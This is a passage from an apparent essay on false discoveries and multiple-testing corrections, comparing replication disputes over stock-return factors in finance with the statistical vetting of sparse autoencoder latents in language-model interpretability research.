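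Harvey and colleagues recommended that a new factor should have a t-statistic above 3.0. This threshold is a rounded judgement, and other defensible choices would change it substantially. In the same model, a false discovery rate of 5% requires a t-statistic of only 2.27, hardly more than the old convention. But if two thirds of the marginal results are missing instead of half, the estimated number of factors tried rises to 2,696, with 72% of them worthless, and the t-statistic required for a 1% false discovery rate rises to 3.38. Nobody can observe the missing results, so we can't tell from the data which assumption is right. Harvey and colleagues thought 3.0 was more likely too low than too high, because they had sampled few working papers and finance journals seldom publish replications that might expose false factors.

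They conclude in their abstract that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false". By their own counts, a majority of the significant factors fail only under Bonferroni (53%). The share is 48% under Holm, and 45% or 27% under Benjamini-Yekutieli. The conclusion also depends on counting every factor that fails as false, although, as Andrew Chen has objected, a real factor can fail a strict test.

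Harvey and colleagues argued that a factor derived from economic theory deserves a lower hurdle than other factors, because theories rest on a few principles and leave less room for data mining. They didn't say how much lower, but held that a t-ratio of 2.0 is too low even for these factors. Their argument is sound if the theory came first. An economist who finds a strong factor and then writes a theory to fit it has searched just as widely as one who offers no theory.

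Interpretability has less theory than finance. A researcher might reasonably predict that a model which completes "Anna gave the keys to" must represent who else is in the sentence. But such a prediction rarely specifies the layer, let alone the direction, so there are still thousands of places to look. A lower hurdle seems justified only when a researcher has written down a specific location in advance, for example because an earlier study found the feature there in a similar model.

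### Knockoffs for latents

Few interpretability researchers have tried to control the false discovery rate for latents. Enkhbayar (2025) did so in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* with knockoffs, which are artificial variables that serve as a control group. The researcher generates a knockoff for each latent, without looking at the labels, so that it has the same statistical relationships with the other latents. If a latent predicts the labels no better than its knockoff does, there is no reason to believe the latent is related to them.

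The study used Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and an existing SAE with 32,768 latents for one of its layers. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative, through the model. The method needs more sentences than latents, so he kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation.

He then generated 512 knockoffs and fitted one logistic regression to all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero. Each latent's score was the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's:

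W = |coefficient of the latent| − |coefficient of its knockoff|

A worthless latent should lose to its knockoff as often as it wins, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive scores are due to luck. To aim for a false discovery rate of 10%, Enkhbayar took the smallest threshold t for which

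(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. For the inequality to hold, at most 11 latents can have scored below −0.158. This is reasonable evidence that the 129 did not pass by luck alone. The design is also better than correcting 512 separate correlations, because the knockoffs account for overlaps between latents.

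However, the guarantee depends on knockoffs that are statistically interchangeable with the originals. Enkhbayar states that the approach makes no assumption of normality, but generates the knockoffs from a normal distribution. SAE latents are far from normal, since they are never negative and are usually zero. One of the top-scoring latents was active on 5.2% of the sentences. A normal variable with the same mean and standard deviation would be below zero on about 41% of them and almost never exactly zero, so the knockoff would be easy to distinguish from the original.

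This may do little harm to the selection of common latents, because a penalised regression depends mostly on averages and correlations, which the knockoffs do match. It could matter more for rare latents. A simulation could check this by generating artificial labels from a few known latents, running the method, and counting how many of the selected latents are wrong. Enkhbayar does not report such a simulation.

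Enkhbayar also describes the 383 unselected latents as noise or spurious correlations, which the study's method can't support. Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information about the label beyond what the other latents provide. If two latents both respond to "awful", neither adds much to the other, and the method may select neither. When latents overlap heavily, this recipe also produces knockoffs that closely resemble the originals, so even an informative latent may not score much higher than its knockoff.

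Enkhbayar interprets the most negative scores as a sign that those latents are actively misleading, but under the method's assumptions such scores arise by chance. He also suggests reporting that at most 10% of the 129 are false. The false discovery rate is an average over many repetitions, so the false share in any single list can exceed 10%.

Some of the supporting figures are weak too. The average score of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average size of the other scores, and Enkhbayar compares this with a usual threshold of 2 to 3. But he selected the latents for their high scores, and choosing the top quarter of random numbers from a normal distribution around zero would already give a ratio of about 2. The regression's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the sentences it was fitted to, so it probably overstates how well the latents predict sentiment in new text. Knockoffs are generated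 randomly, and the study used a single seed, so we don't know how many of the 129 latents would be selected again with a different seed.

Enkhbayar chose latents by activity, without using the labels, so the choice does not bias the error rate. But it limits the result to the most active 1.6% of the dictionary. The highest-scoring latent was active on 74% of the sentences, which would be surprising for a specific sentiment detector. The test left out most rare latents, which may respond to more specific things.

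The largest gap in these corrections is that a latent can pass them even if the model does not use it. Enkhbayar sets out to find genuine computational patterns, but concedes that his method identifies only statistical association, which need not be causal. Since a probe could predict sentiment from BERT with random weights, latents from such a network would probably pass the knockoff test too. Controlling the false discovery rate limits false associations, but does not show how many of the true ones the model uses.

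### Testing every concept in a set of texts

Association is enough if the question is about the texts rather than the network. In *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) uses SAE latents to help economists compare written answers to survey questions. Carlson runs each answer through a language model with an SAE and records whether each latent was active anywhere in the answer. The result is a large table of ones and zeros with a column for each latent.

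In one application, participants in an experiment explained why another person had joined a campaign against defunding the police. Half had seen a version of that person's tweet that provided "social cover", a respectable reason for an unpopular opinion. Across the 1,033 answers, 12,005 latents were active at least once, and Carlson tested each one for a difference between the two groups.

Carlson set the cutoff with a bootstrap. Each round multiplies every answer's deviation from the average by its own random number and recalculates all 12,005 statistics. The same number applies to all the latents in an answer, which preserves the correlations between them. He repeated this 10,000 times to find how large the biggest statistic gets by chance. With the family-wise error rate held at 5%, two latents passed, both for references to articles. The share of answers in which each was active was about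 13 percentage points higher in the group with social cover. A plain Bonferroni correction, which requires a t-statistic of about 4.6, would have picked the same two latents, so allowing for dependence did not change the result.

Carlson then relaxed the standard to a 5% chance of five or more false discoveries, so the bootstrap used the fifth-largest statistic. Eleven latents passed. One of the new ones responded to mentions of a prestigious author or institution. Another, which was less common in the group with social cover, responded to words expressing uncertainty. The relaxed standard does not limit the chance that four of the eleven are false. The eleven also represent fewer than eleven separate findings, because the descriptions of seven of them mention articles.

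Carlson cites HypotheSAEs, a method by Rajiv Movva and colleagues that uses SAE features to generate hypotheses, as further support for using such features in social science. A researcher can shortlist hypotheses on one set of texts and test them on another. Testing 20 hypotheses under Bonferroni requires a t-statistic of about 3.0, instead of the 4.6 required to test everything at once. With only 1,033 answers, the two approaches perform almost equally well. Testing everything at once can detect a correlation of about 0.14, while testing a shortlist on half of the answers can detect one of about 0.13, provided the right hypothesis made the shortlist. When new text is easy to get, the shortlist is clearly better because the researcher doesn't have to split the data.

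Carlson's other application shows that passing a corrected test can mean little. He took 503 answers to a question about the causes of inflation and tested 3,915 latents against the null that the latent is never active in such answers. Under his version of the test, 818 passed. But he had already removed every latent that was never active in the sample, so the null was false for all 3,915 before he tested them. His more useful results are the confidence intervals for how common each concept is, which he adjusted for the number of latents. A latent for political commentary, for example, was active in between 84% and 94% of answers. He kept the list in his main table readable by selecting on effect size, including only the 11 latents whose intervals lay entirely above 20%.

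### A fixed history and unlimited text

In finance, a hurdle for the t-statistic is also a hurdle for the size of the effect. Harvey and Liu write the t-statistic of a strategy as

t = S × √T

where T is the number of months and S is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. The portfolio in the earlier worked example, with an average return of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 4%, has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.125. It needs 576 months, or 48 years, to reach a t-statistic of 3. A strategy with a tenth of that return and the same volatility would need 4,800 years. With fifty years of data, anything this volatile has to earn about 0.49% a month to pass 3.0, so a trivial strategy can get through only by luck.

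Harvey and Liu use a correction for multiple tests to reduce the estimated effect. Their example is a strategy with 20 years of monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75, which has a p-value of 0.08%. If it was the best of 200 independent attempts, the chance of a result this good would be about 15% even if all 200 strategies were worthless. A Sharpe ratio of 0.32 would have the same 15% p-value in a single test, so they reduce the strategy's ratio to 0.32, a cut of nearly 60%.

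The conversion depends on T being fixed, and for a network it isn't. A researcher can run the model on another million sentences overnight. For a dictionary of 32,768 latents, Bonferroni at 5% requires a result about 4.8 standard errors from zero. The correlation that this represents depends on the number of examples:

| Examples | Smallest correlation that passes | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
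| 300 | 0.28 | 7.7% |
| 4,096 | 0.075 | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.028 | 0.08% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.002% |

With 300 reviews, the correction works as intended, since the best of 32,768 worthless latents would typically reach a correlation of about 0.24 and fail. With a million reviews, it still blocks worthless latents, but it lets through the many latents that have even a very weak correlation with the label. If positive reviews are slightly longer than negative ones, or contain more exclamation marks, every latent that responds to length or punctuation has a real correlation with sentiment. None of these would be a false discovery in the statistical sense, but few would be worth reporting.

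Interventions have the same problem. Adding almost any direction to a network's activations will change the output probabilities, so the null hypothesis of exactly zero effect is nearly always false. With enough prompts, a researcher could show a statistically significant effect of nearly every latent on nearly every behaviour, even with a t-statistic hurdle of 3.0 or 5.0.

A better approach is to test whether a correlation exceeds some minimum worth caring about, say 0.1, rather than whether it differs from zero, while still correcting for 32,768 tests. A latent would then need an observed correlation of about 0.17 to pass with 4,096 examples, and about 0.105 with a million. More data lowers the threshold toward 0.1 instead of toward zero, so the test becomes more sensitive without admitting trivial effects.

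Data for networks can still be limited. Reliable human labels cost money. Tokens from the same review resemble one another, so 1,000 reviews of 200 tokens each provide far fewer than 200,000 independent examples, and a researcher who treats every token as independent will get t-statistics that are much too high. In these situations, noise can still produce false findings, and the ordinary corrections are still useful.

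Choosing the minimum effect size is the hard part. Investors can use trading costs, because a strategy that earns less than it costs to trade is worthless to them, however statistically significant its returns are. Interpretability has no equivalent. Whether a latent that shifts the probability of a refusal by two percentage points is important depends on what someone intends to do with it. Researchers have to decide that before they look at the results, or the minimum becomes another choice they can adjust to fit those results.

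## How many published factors are false

Economists who have re-examined the factor literature disagree sharply about how much of it holds up. One team found that 82% of published strategies fail, and another reproduced almost every result it tried. The teams were largely answering different questions, so neither finding is an estimate of how many factors are false.

### The case that most factors fail

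*Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2020) used one procedure to test 452 anomalies, meaning return patterns that standard theory doesn't explain. Of these, 65% failed to reach a t-statistic of 1.96. When the cutoff was raised to 2.78 to allow for multiple testing, 82% failed. Anomalies based on trading frictions, such as how easily investors can trade a stock, did worst, with 96% failing even at 1.96. The anomalies that survived earned much less than the original papers had reported.

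The procedure gives little weight to microcaps, the smallest listed companies. Hou and colleagues found that microcaps make up 60.7% of stocks but only 3.2% of the market's value. Many earlier studies gave every stock in a portfolio the same weight, which let microcaps dominate. Suppose a characteristic earns 1% a month among microcaps and 0.1% among other stocks. In portfolios with the same mix of stocks as the whole market, the return would be 0.65% a month with equal weights and 0.13% with weights based on market value.

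Hou and colleagues weighted stocks by market value. They also set the cutoffs between portfolios using only New York Stock Exchange stocks, which tend to be larger, so that microcaps could not fill the top and bottom groups. They also complained that hundreds of studies rely on ordinary regressions, which a few extreme microcaps can sway, as quoted in *Pockets of Replicability (Post#5)*, a Systematically Biased blog post on the dispute.

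This approach is reasonable because microcaps are expensive to trade and, at 3% of the market, have little room for large investors. Applying one procedure to every anomaly also removes the original authors' freedom to choose whichever analysis looked best. *Replicating and Digesting Anomalies in the Chinese A-share Market* applied a similar procedure to 469 variables in mainland China and found that 83% were insignificant. But China's modern stock exchanges date only from 1990, and even a real factor may have a low t-statistic over such a short history.

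### What the original papers had found

Chen and Zimmermann (2021), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, checked the original papers and found that Hou and colleagues' 452 anomalies came from only 240 characteristics. The other 212 were the same strategies with the stocks re-sorted more or less often. Only 118 of the 240 had clearly produced significant long-short returns in the original papers. Hou and colleagues also listed several measures of earnings quality, such as how smooth a company's earnings are, among the influential anomalies that failed to replicate, but the paper that introduced these measures had never shown that they predict raw returns.

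When Chen and Zimmermann followed the original methods and sample periods, 117 of the 118 had t-statistics above 1.96, and the other had 1.93. In their own larger collection, 158 of 161 clear predictors exceeded 1.96. The new t-statistics were also similar in size to the original ones. A regression of the new on the original had a slope of 0.88 and explained 82% of the variation.

In their later review, Chen and Zimmermann say that about 26% of Hou and colleagues' strategies were clearly significant in the original papers. They appear to have divided the 118 clearly significant characteristics by all 452 strategies, which counts every alternative rebalancing schedule as a strategy that the original papers had not shown to work. The share is 49% if the 118 are divided by the 240 characteristics instead. Either way, Hou and colleagues counted many strategies as failed replications when the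 original papers had no clear positive result to replicate.

The treatment of microcaps accounts for only about a third of the failures that Hou and colleagues found. When they repeated their tests on the original sample periods, about 65% of the anomalies failed under their own procedure, and 43% still failed with equal weights and cutoffs based on all exchanges. Chen and Zimmermann attribute the remaining failures mainly to strategies that the original papers had not shown to work. They also object that Hou and colleagues altered some definitions without a stated rule, turning two measures of bankruptcy risk into eight anomalies.

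Reproducing a result on the same data shows only that the original calculation was correct. If a factor's high returns were due to luck, the same data will show them again. Chen and Zimmermann's near-perfect reproduction rate therefore doesn't show how many factors are real.

Hou and colleagues' failure rate can't be read as the share of published factors that are false. Chen and Zimmermann found that weighting stocks by market value lowered average returns by about 35%. They attribute this to mispricing lasting longer in stocks that are hard to trade. A pattern that exists only among microcaps isn't a product of chance, even though it may be useless to a pension fund.

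### An upper bound on the false share

The economist Andrew Chen has proposed a simple way to limit how many findings can be false. A worthless strategy has a 5% chance of a t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction. By Bayes' rule, the false discovery rate (FDR) among strategies that pass is

FDR = 5% × (share of all strategies that are worthless) / (share of all strategies that pass)

Nobody knows the share that are worthless, but it can't be more than 100%. Therefore

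FDR ≤ 5% / (share of all strategies that pass)

The share of strategies that pass has to be measured on a set that includes the failures. Chen used about 29,000 strategies that a computer had generated from accounting data. About 33% of them, or 9,570, passed. If all 29,000 were worthless, about 1,450 would pass by luck, so at most about 1,450 of the 9,570 that passed, or 15%, are false.

That bound is too pessimistic, because if all the strategies were worthless, far fewer than 33% would have passed. The statistician John Storey's refinement uses the weakest results to estimate how many can be worthless. Luck alone puts 38.3% of t-statistics between −0.5 and 0.5, but only 21.5% of the mined strategies fell there. Even if every strategy in that range were worthless, the worthless share of the whole set could be at most

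21.5% / 38.3% = 56%

Multiplying the first bound by 56% lowers it to about 9%.

To apply these bounds to published factors, Chen assumes that economists find real predictors at least as often as a computer that combines accounting variables blindly. That seems reasonable, but the 5% also depends on each strategy being tested only once. This holds for the computer, which followed a fixed recipe, but an economist could have tried several versions of a worthless factor.

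The bounds are also much weaker with the value weights that Hou and colleagues prefer:

| Weights and returns | Share with t beyond 2 | Simple bound | Storey's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, raw returns | 32.5% | 15% | 9% |
| Equal weights, adjusted for the market | 35.9% | 14% | 7% |
| Value weights, raw returns | 10.7% | 47% | 41% |
| Value weights, adjusted for the market | 17.1% | 29% | 22% |

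A bound of 47% means that the data no longer rule out a false share that high, though the actual share may be lower. With raw, value-weighted returns, only about twice as many mined strategies pass as would by luck, so this method reveals little about them.

Chen also derived a bound from published t-statistics alone. Suppose that the t-statistics of everything economists tried, ignoring their signs, follow an exponential distribution, and that journals publish those above 2. In an exponential distribution, the average distance above any cutoff equals the average of the whole distribution. A set of 77 published t-statistics had an average of 4.57, which is 2.57 above the cutoff. The average over everything tried would then also be 2.57, and the share above 2 would be

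e^(−2/2.57) = 46%

This gives a bound of 5% / 46%, or about 11%. The bound relies on the assumed shape to estimate the results nobody published. In Chen's simulations, it could fail when around 90% of the factors tried were worthless, because their results then cluster below 2, where the published results don't show them. Chen considers this unlikely, since the mined strategies show no such cluster.

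### False and insignificant

These bounds seem to contradict Harvey and colleagues' conclusion that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false, but their preferred model implies a figure close to Chen's. In that model, 44% of the factors tried are worthless. When Chen simulated it, about 9% of the factors with t-statistics beyond 2 were false.

Chen argues that Harvey and colleagues treated "insignificant" as "false". In statistics, a false discovery is a result that passes the test even though there is no real effect. Harvey and colleagues instead counted every published factor that failed their stricter tests as false. By that standard, some factors in their own model count as false despite true average returns of 0.75% or even 1.5% a month. The count also depends on the choice of test, so two economists could agree about the factors' returns but disagree about how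 many factors are false.

Harvey and colleagues describe the typical null hypothesis as the claim that a factor is not significant, so that an insignificant factor makes the null true. Harvey and Liu kept to this usage in a 2020 paper on 18,000 mechanically generated strategies. They gave the fraction of true strategies as 0.000% under Benjamini-Yekutieli at the 5% level, and 0.006% at the 10% level. But the number of true strategies can't depend on the error rate a researcher chooses. Using Storey's method on the same strategies, Chen calculated that at least 11% must be real.

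A better defence of Harvey and colleagues is that nobody knows how many factors economists tried. In the harsher version of their model, economists tried 2,696 factors and 72% were worthless. They would have tested about 1,940 worthless factors, and 5% of those, or 97, would have passed by luck. Even if journals had published all 97, these false factors would make up only a third of the 296 significant factors in the catalogue.

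The published t-statistics would also be hard to explain if most predictors were false. Of the 183 predictors in Chen and Zimmermann's data with t-statistics above 2, 121 are above 3. Even if all 62 weaker predictors were false, at least 30 of the stronger ones would also have to be false to make a majority. A worthless strategy gets a t-statistic beyond 3 by luck only 0.27% of the time, so economists would have had to test about 11,000 worthless strategies once each to find 30. Testing each strategy in several ways would reduce that number, but the unreported search would still have to be very large.

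### Shrinking the estimates

Dividing factors into true and false loses information, because a real factor can still be much weaker than it looks. Shrinkage addresses this by adjusting the size of each estimate. Suppose each factor's true return, measured in standard errors, comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Its t-statistic adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate of the true return is then

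corrected t = t × s² / (s² + 1)

If real differences between factors are large compared with the noise, s is large and the correction is small. Chen and Zimmermann estimated s from the spread of published t-statistics and found a value of about 3, which means shrinking each t-statistic by a tenth:

| Spread of true returns (s) | Correction | Corrected value of a t-statistic of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.6 |
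| 1 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 10% | 2.7 |

The formula needs no further adjustment for publication bias if journals select only on the t-statistic. Once we know that a factor's t-statistic is 3, the fact that it was published adds no information about its true return. Publication bias still matters for estimating s, because the weaker results are missing.

Different models give similar average corrections for luck across published factors. Chen and Zimmermann report corrections between 8% and 17% from their own models and calculate 13% from Harvey and colleagues' model. These figures indicate that luck accounts for a modest part of the reported returns. The returns may still not continue, and they have fallen by more than this since publication.

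### How related factors can support one another

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, argue that related factors can make each other more believable. The usual worry about the factor zoo is that having more factors makes each one less believable. They assembled 153 factors in 93 countries and estimated each factor's alpha, the part of its return that its exposure to the market doesn't explain.

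For a single factor, they start from the assumption that alpha is probably near zero and shrink the estimate accordingly:

corrected alpha = estimated alpha / (1 + σ² / (τ²T))

Here σ is the monthly volatility of the factor's return, τ is the spread of true alphas, and T is the number of months. They scale each factor to a volatility of 10% a year, or about 2.9% a month. If τ is 0.36% a month, which is close to their estimate after allowing for publication bias, a factor's estimated alpha shrinks by 13% with 35 years of data and by 52% with five years.

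The full model is hierarchical, meaning that it groups factors and lets the members of a group share information:

alpha = group effect + characteristic effect + individual effect

A book-to-market portfolio in the United States, for example, belongs to a group of value factors. The group effect is what all value factors share, the characteristic effect is what book-to-market portfolios share across regions, and the individual effect is specific to the American portfolio. The model assumes that each effect averages zero and uses the data to estimate how much each one varies.

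Suppose a factor has an estimated alpha of 0.40% a month and so little data that the correction halves the estimate, to 0.20%. Now add a second factor with the same amount of data, the same estimated alpha and, by assumption, the same true alpha. If their noise is independent, the corrected alpha for both rises to 0.27%. If their noise has a correlation of 0.58, typical within Jensen and colleagues' groups, it rises only to 0.22%, and if the second factor is a perfect copy of the first, it stays at 0.20%.

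A related factor with a low estimated alpha has the opposite effect. If the second factor had an estimated alpha of zero and independent noise, the corrected alpha for both would be only 0.13%. Something similar happened to an American factor based on yearly growth in companies' book equity. With American data alone, Jensen and colleagues estimated its alpha at 0.22% a month with an uncertainty of 0.095%, which passes the usual test. Adding international data reduced the uncertainty to 0.077% but also lowered the estimate to 0.13%, so the factor no longer passed. Under this model, publishing more factors therefore doesn't automatically strengthen the evidence for them.

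Jensen and colleagues explain step by step how they get from Hou and colleagues' success rate of 35% to their own:

| Step | Share of factors that replicate |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' result | 35% |
| Jensen and colleagues' factors and data, raw returns | 55.6% |
| Leave out 34 factors without a significant original result | 61.3% |
| Test alpha instead of raw returns | 82.4% |
| Apply Benjamini-Yekutieli | 75.6% |
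| Use the hierarchical model instead | 82.4% |
| Use the model on worldwide factors | 82.4% |

After the first step, the largest increase comes from replacing raw returns with alphas, before the hierarchical model is applied. This is reasonable if the question is whether the CAPM explains a factor's returns. If the theory behind buying low-beta stocks and selling high-beta stocks is right, the strategy should have a raw return near zero and a positive alpha, so a test of raw returns would count a correct prediction as a failure. But the 61.3% figure is the relevant one for an economist who wants to know whether a strategy made money before any adjustment.

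The first step also includes changes in how they built the portfolios. They sorted stocks into thirds instead of tenths and limited the weight of the largest companies. Microcaps do not seem to drive their results, though, since the rate under the hierarchical model was 77.3% among the largest fifth of stocks by New York Stock Exchange cutoffs and 68.1% among the smallest companies.

The worldwide figure is weaker confirmation than it seems because Jensen and colleagues weighted countries by the size of their stock markets, which gives the United States a large weight. They also report a false discovery rate of only 0.1%, but in their model a factor is false only if its true alpha is zero or negative. A factor with a true alpha of 0.01% a month therefore counts as true, although no investor would care about it. Kelly and Pedersen also work for the investment firm AQR Capital Management, as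 the paper discloses. The team released its data and code, so sceptics can change these choices and recalculate.

### The cost of missing real findings

A stricter hurdle removes false findings, but it also removes real ones. Harvey and colleagues' invented example of 700 factors has room for both kinds of error:

| | Unpublished | Published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 500 | 50 | 550 |
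| Real | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 600 | 100 | 700 |

Two thirds of the real factors are missing from the published list. Suppose journals publish factors with t-statistics above 2, and all the real factors are equally strong. For a third of them to pass, each must have a true return of about 1.6 standard errors. If journals raised the hurdle to 3, only about 11 of the 150 real factors would pass. If each worthless factor were tested only once, one or two would also pass. The published list would be much more reliable, but it would leave out about 139 real factors.

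Chen's simulation of Harvey and colleagues' model shows the same trade-off with more realistic numbers. A hurdle of 2.95 gave about 210 discoveries, two of them false. Lowering it to 2.27 gave 305, 13 of them false. The lower hurdle therefore added 84 real factors and 11 false ones.

To see what such a trade-off would have meant for investors, Jensen and colleagues tracked the factors that passed under their model but failed under Benjamini-Yekutieli. They chose the factors again each year using only the data available at the time, and measured returns after the original studies' samples ended. From 1990 to 2020, the average of these factors in the United States had an alpha of 0.93 times its volatility, with a t-statistic above 5. The stricter rule would have discarded a group of factors that was clearly profitable before trading costs. This doesn't show that every factor in the group was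 real, but the group could be profitable even if some were not.

### The unknown share of real features

Chen's argument depends on how often candidates are real, which interpretability researchers have not estimated. Its importance is easy to see with the 32,768 latents of the earlier film-review example. Suppose a researcher tests each latent at the 5% level and has enough data to detect every real one:

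| Share of latents that are real | Real findings | False findings | False share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 33 | 1,637 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 328 | 1,622 | 83% |
| 1 in 10 | 3,277 | 1,475 | 31% |
| 1 in 2 | 16,384 | 819 | 5% |

The test is the same in every row, so a reader can't judge how much to trust a finding from the significance level alone. The share will also vary with the question. Many latents may respond to praise in film reviews, but perhaps only a handful, or none, represent an intention to deceive. So a low false discovery rate for one kind of feature isn't evidence of a low rate for another.

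"Real" also needs a stricter definition for networks than for factors. If even a tiny correlation counts, a bound like Chen's could imply that almost every latent is real without showing that the network uses any of them. A useful estimate would count only latents whose effect exceeds a minimum size, preferably measured by intervention.

Shrinkage should be easier to apply to latents than to factors, because a researcher can see the whole dictionary, including the failures. Noise alone gives correlations measured on 300 reviews a standard deviation of about 0.058. If the observed correlations across the dictionary had a standard deviation of 0.07, about 31% of their variance would be real. An observed correlation of 0.30 would then shrink to about 0.09.

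But this calculation assumes that true correlations follow a normal distribution. If nearly all latents are irrelevant and a few are excellent sentiment detectors, the formula will shrink the excellent ones far too much. A model that allows for many near-zero effects and a few large ones would be safer.

Researchers could also pool evidence across networks, much as Jensen and colleagues pooled it across countries. Finding similar refusal directions in five models would strengthen the case for each, but less so if the models were trained on mostly the same text, since their errors might be related.

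Missing a real feature can be a worse mistake than flagging a false one. For someone checking a model for any sign of deception, overlooking one relevant latent is worse than inspecting twenty irrelevant ones. That favours a loose first screen, followed by strict tests of the latents that pass, using new text and interventions.

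## Comparing findings with mechanical search and random networks

A finding can be statistically solid without reflecting any insight into markets or networks. One check is to compare it with what a procedure that uses no such insight would have found. In finance, a computer can try every ratio it can form from company accounts. In interpretability, researchers can apply the usual analysis to an untrained network, or to an SAE with some of its parts left random.

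### Mining company accounts

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, compared published predictors with a computer search. In the March 2025 version, they started with 241 items from company accounts, such as inventories and long-term debt, plus each company's stock market value. They divided each of these 242 variables, and its yearly change, by each of 65 suitable denominators. After removing duplicates, they had 29,315 ratios and formed a long-short portfolio from each.

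Chen and colleagues compared these ratios with 173 published predictors. For each predictor, the computer selected the ratios with t-statistics beyond 2 in the original paper's sample period, usually about 6,000 of them. The researchers rescaled every strategy to earn 1% a month in that period, then measured what it earned afterwards. The published predictors kept 52% of their original returns and the mined ratios kept 50%, so the research behind a published predictor added 0.02 percentage points a month.

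That difference is too small to distinguish from zero. But the estimated fall in published returns has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the data probably can't rule out a modest advantage for research either.

The result was similar when Chen and colleagues kept only mined ratios whose returns and t-statistics closely matched those of each published predictor. They also looked separately at the two most famous predictors, with these average monthly returns:

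| Strategy | Original sample | Afterwards, to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Book-to-market (sample 1963–1990) | 0.96% | 0.61% |
| Average of 163 matching mined ratios | 0.83% | 0.65% |
| Momentum (sample 1964–1989) | 1.36% | 0.72% |
| Average of 44 matching mined ratios | 1.26% | 0.52% |

Returns on the individual strategies behind these averages varied widely. Among the matches for book-to-market, the ratio of stock issuance to capital expenditure earned 1.00% a month after 1990, while the growth in assets relative to net income earned nothing. To count on the average return, an investor would have had to hold many mined strategies at once.

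The computer search also found many of the economists' ideas. Chen and colleagues used only the returns from 1963 to 1980 and listed the 20 numerators with the highest average t-statistics. They matched all 20 to themes in the published literature, such as investment, share issuance and inventory growth. For instance, companies whose assets grew quickly went on to earn low returns. One of the papers they cite for this theme dates from 2004, 24 years after the search's data ended. From 1981 to 2004, the top ratios earned about as much on average as they had from 1963 to 1980.

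Some of this agreement comes from hindsight. Chen and colleagues already knew the literature when they matched the numerators by hand to only four broad themes. They filed growth in interest expense under "earnings surprise", which is a loose fit. The computer also selected ratios only by their past returns, so it found the patterns decades early without explaining them.

### Two readings of the result

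Chen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to reject the null hypothesis that academic research is data mining. If so, decades of theory and peer review have added little to the prediction of stock returns. But economists may have chosen predictors better than the comparison suggests. The sample covers papers from 1973 to 2016, and the computer could not use past returns, which are the source of momentum and several predictors that have lasted well. Publication may also have weakened the economists' predictors, because traders who read a paper can erode its returns by buying the same stocks. Most of the mined ratios were too obscure for this to happen.

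The other reading is more favourable to data mining, because half of the mined ratios' returns remained afterwards. If the ratios had passed by luck, their returns would have vanished. To see what mining finds when the signals are meaningless, Chen and colleagues ran an exercise that Campbell Harvey had proposed. They grouped stocks by the first, second and third letters of their ticker symbols, which gave 80 groups and 3,160 pairs. For each pair, they bought one group and sold the other short. About 158 of these strategies should exceed a t-statistic of 2 by luck. The strategies that passed later earned approximately nothing.

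The accounting search covered nine times as many strategies as the ticker search, yet its results lasted. A wide search is therefore not necessarily bad, and much depends on whether the data contains anything to find. Company accounts do, partly because accountants and investors have spent a long time deciding which figures are worth recording, so even a computer with no insight of its own could benefit from their judgment.

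### Theories and reliability

Harvey and colleagues argue for a lower hurdle for factors derived from theory, which assumes that theory makes a predictor more reliable. Chen and colleagues tested this assumption. They read the papers behind the 173 predictors and sorted the predictors by the explanation given for their returns. The explanation was a reward for risk for 34 predictors, investors' mistakes or other mispricing for 105, and not clearly either for the remaining 34.

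Returns on the risk-based predictors fell by about 66% after the original sample, compared with 43% for the rest. Rewards for risk should be the most durable, because investors who learn about a risk still want payment for bearing it. The 23-point gap has a standard error of about 15, so it is too uncertain to show that a risk theory makes a predictor worse, but there is no sign that it helps.

Mathematical rigour didn't help either. Only 24 of the predictors came with a mathematical model, and the more rigorous the model, the less of the return persisted on average. One of the most rigorous was Tuzel's 2010 model, in which companies with a lot of real estate are riskier, so their stocks earn more. Tuzel fitted the model carefully to the American economy, but the strategy earned only 0.08% a month from the end of the paper's sample in 2005 until 2023. Only six predictors had models of this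 kind, too few to show that rigour is generally harmful.

To explain these results, Chen and colleagues divide a predictor's measured return into two parts:

measured return = lasting part + temporary part

A theory makes findings more reliable only if the predictors it suggests retain more of their return than others with the same measured return. Shortening the list of candidates isn't enough, nor even is proposing the theory before seeing the data. By this reasoning, an economist who wants a lower statistical hurdle should show that earlier predictors from similar theories have lasted unusually well, but those from risk-based theories have not.

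In interpretability, the closest thing to a theory is often just the label a researcher or language model gives a latent. Plausible labels are easy to write, as the random networks below show.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers have long used random networks to check interpretability methods. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a network's decision. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that replacing a network's weights with random numbers can still leave these maps looking plausible. A related check for probes is the control task, which trains the probe on meaningless labels, such as a random label for each word in the vocabulary. If the probe learns these almost as well as the real labels, its accuracy may come largely from memorising words.

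Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on several altered versions:

- The model at step 0, with the random weights it had before training.
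- A model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings left in place. Embeddings are the numbers a model first assigns to each token.
- A control, which was the trained model with a fresh random embedding every time a token appeared, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

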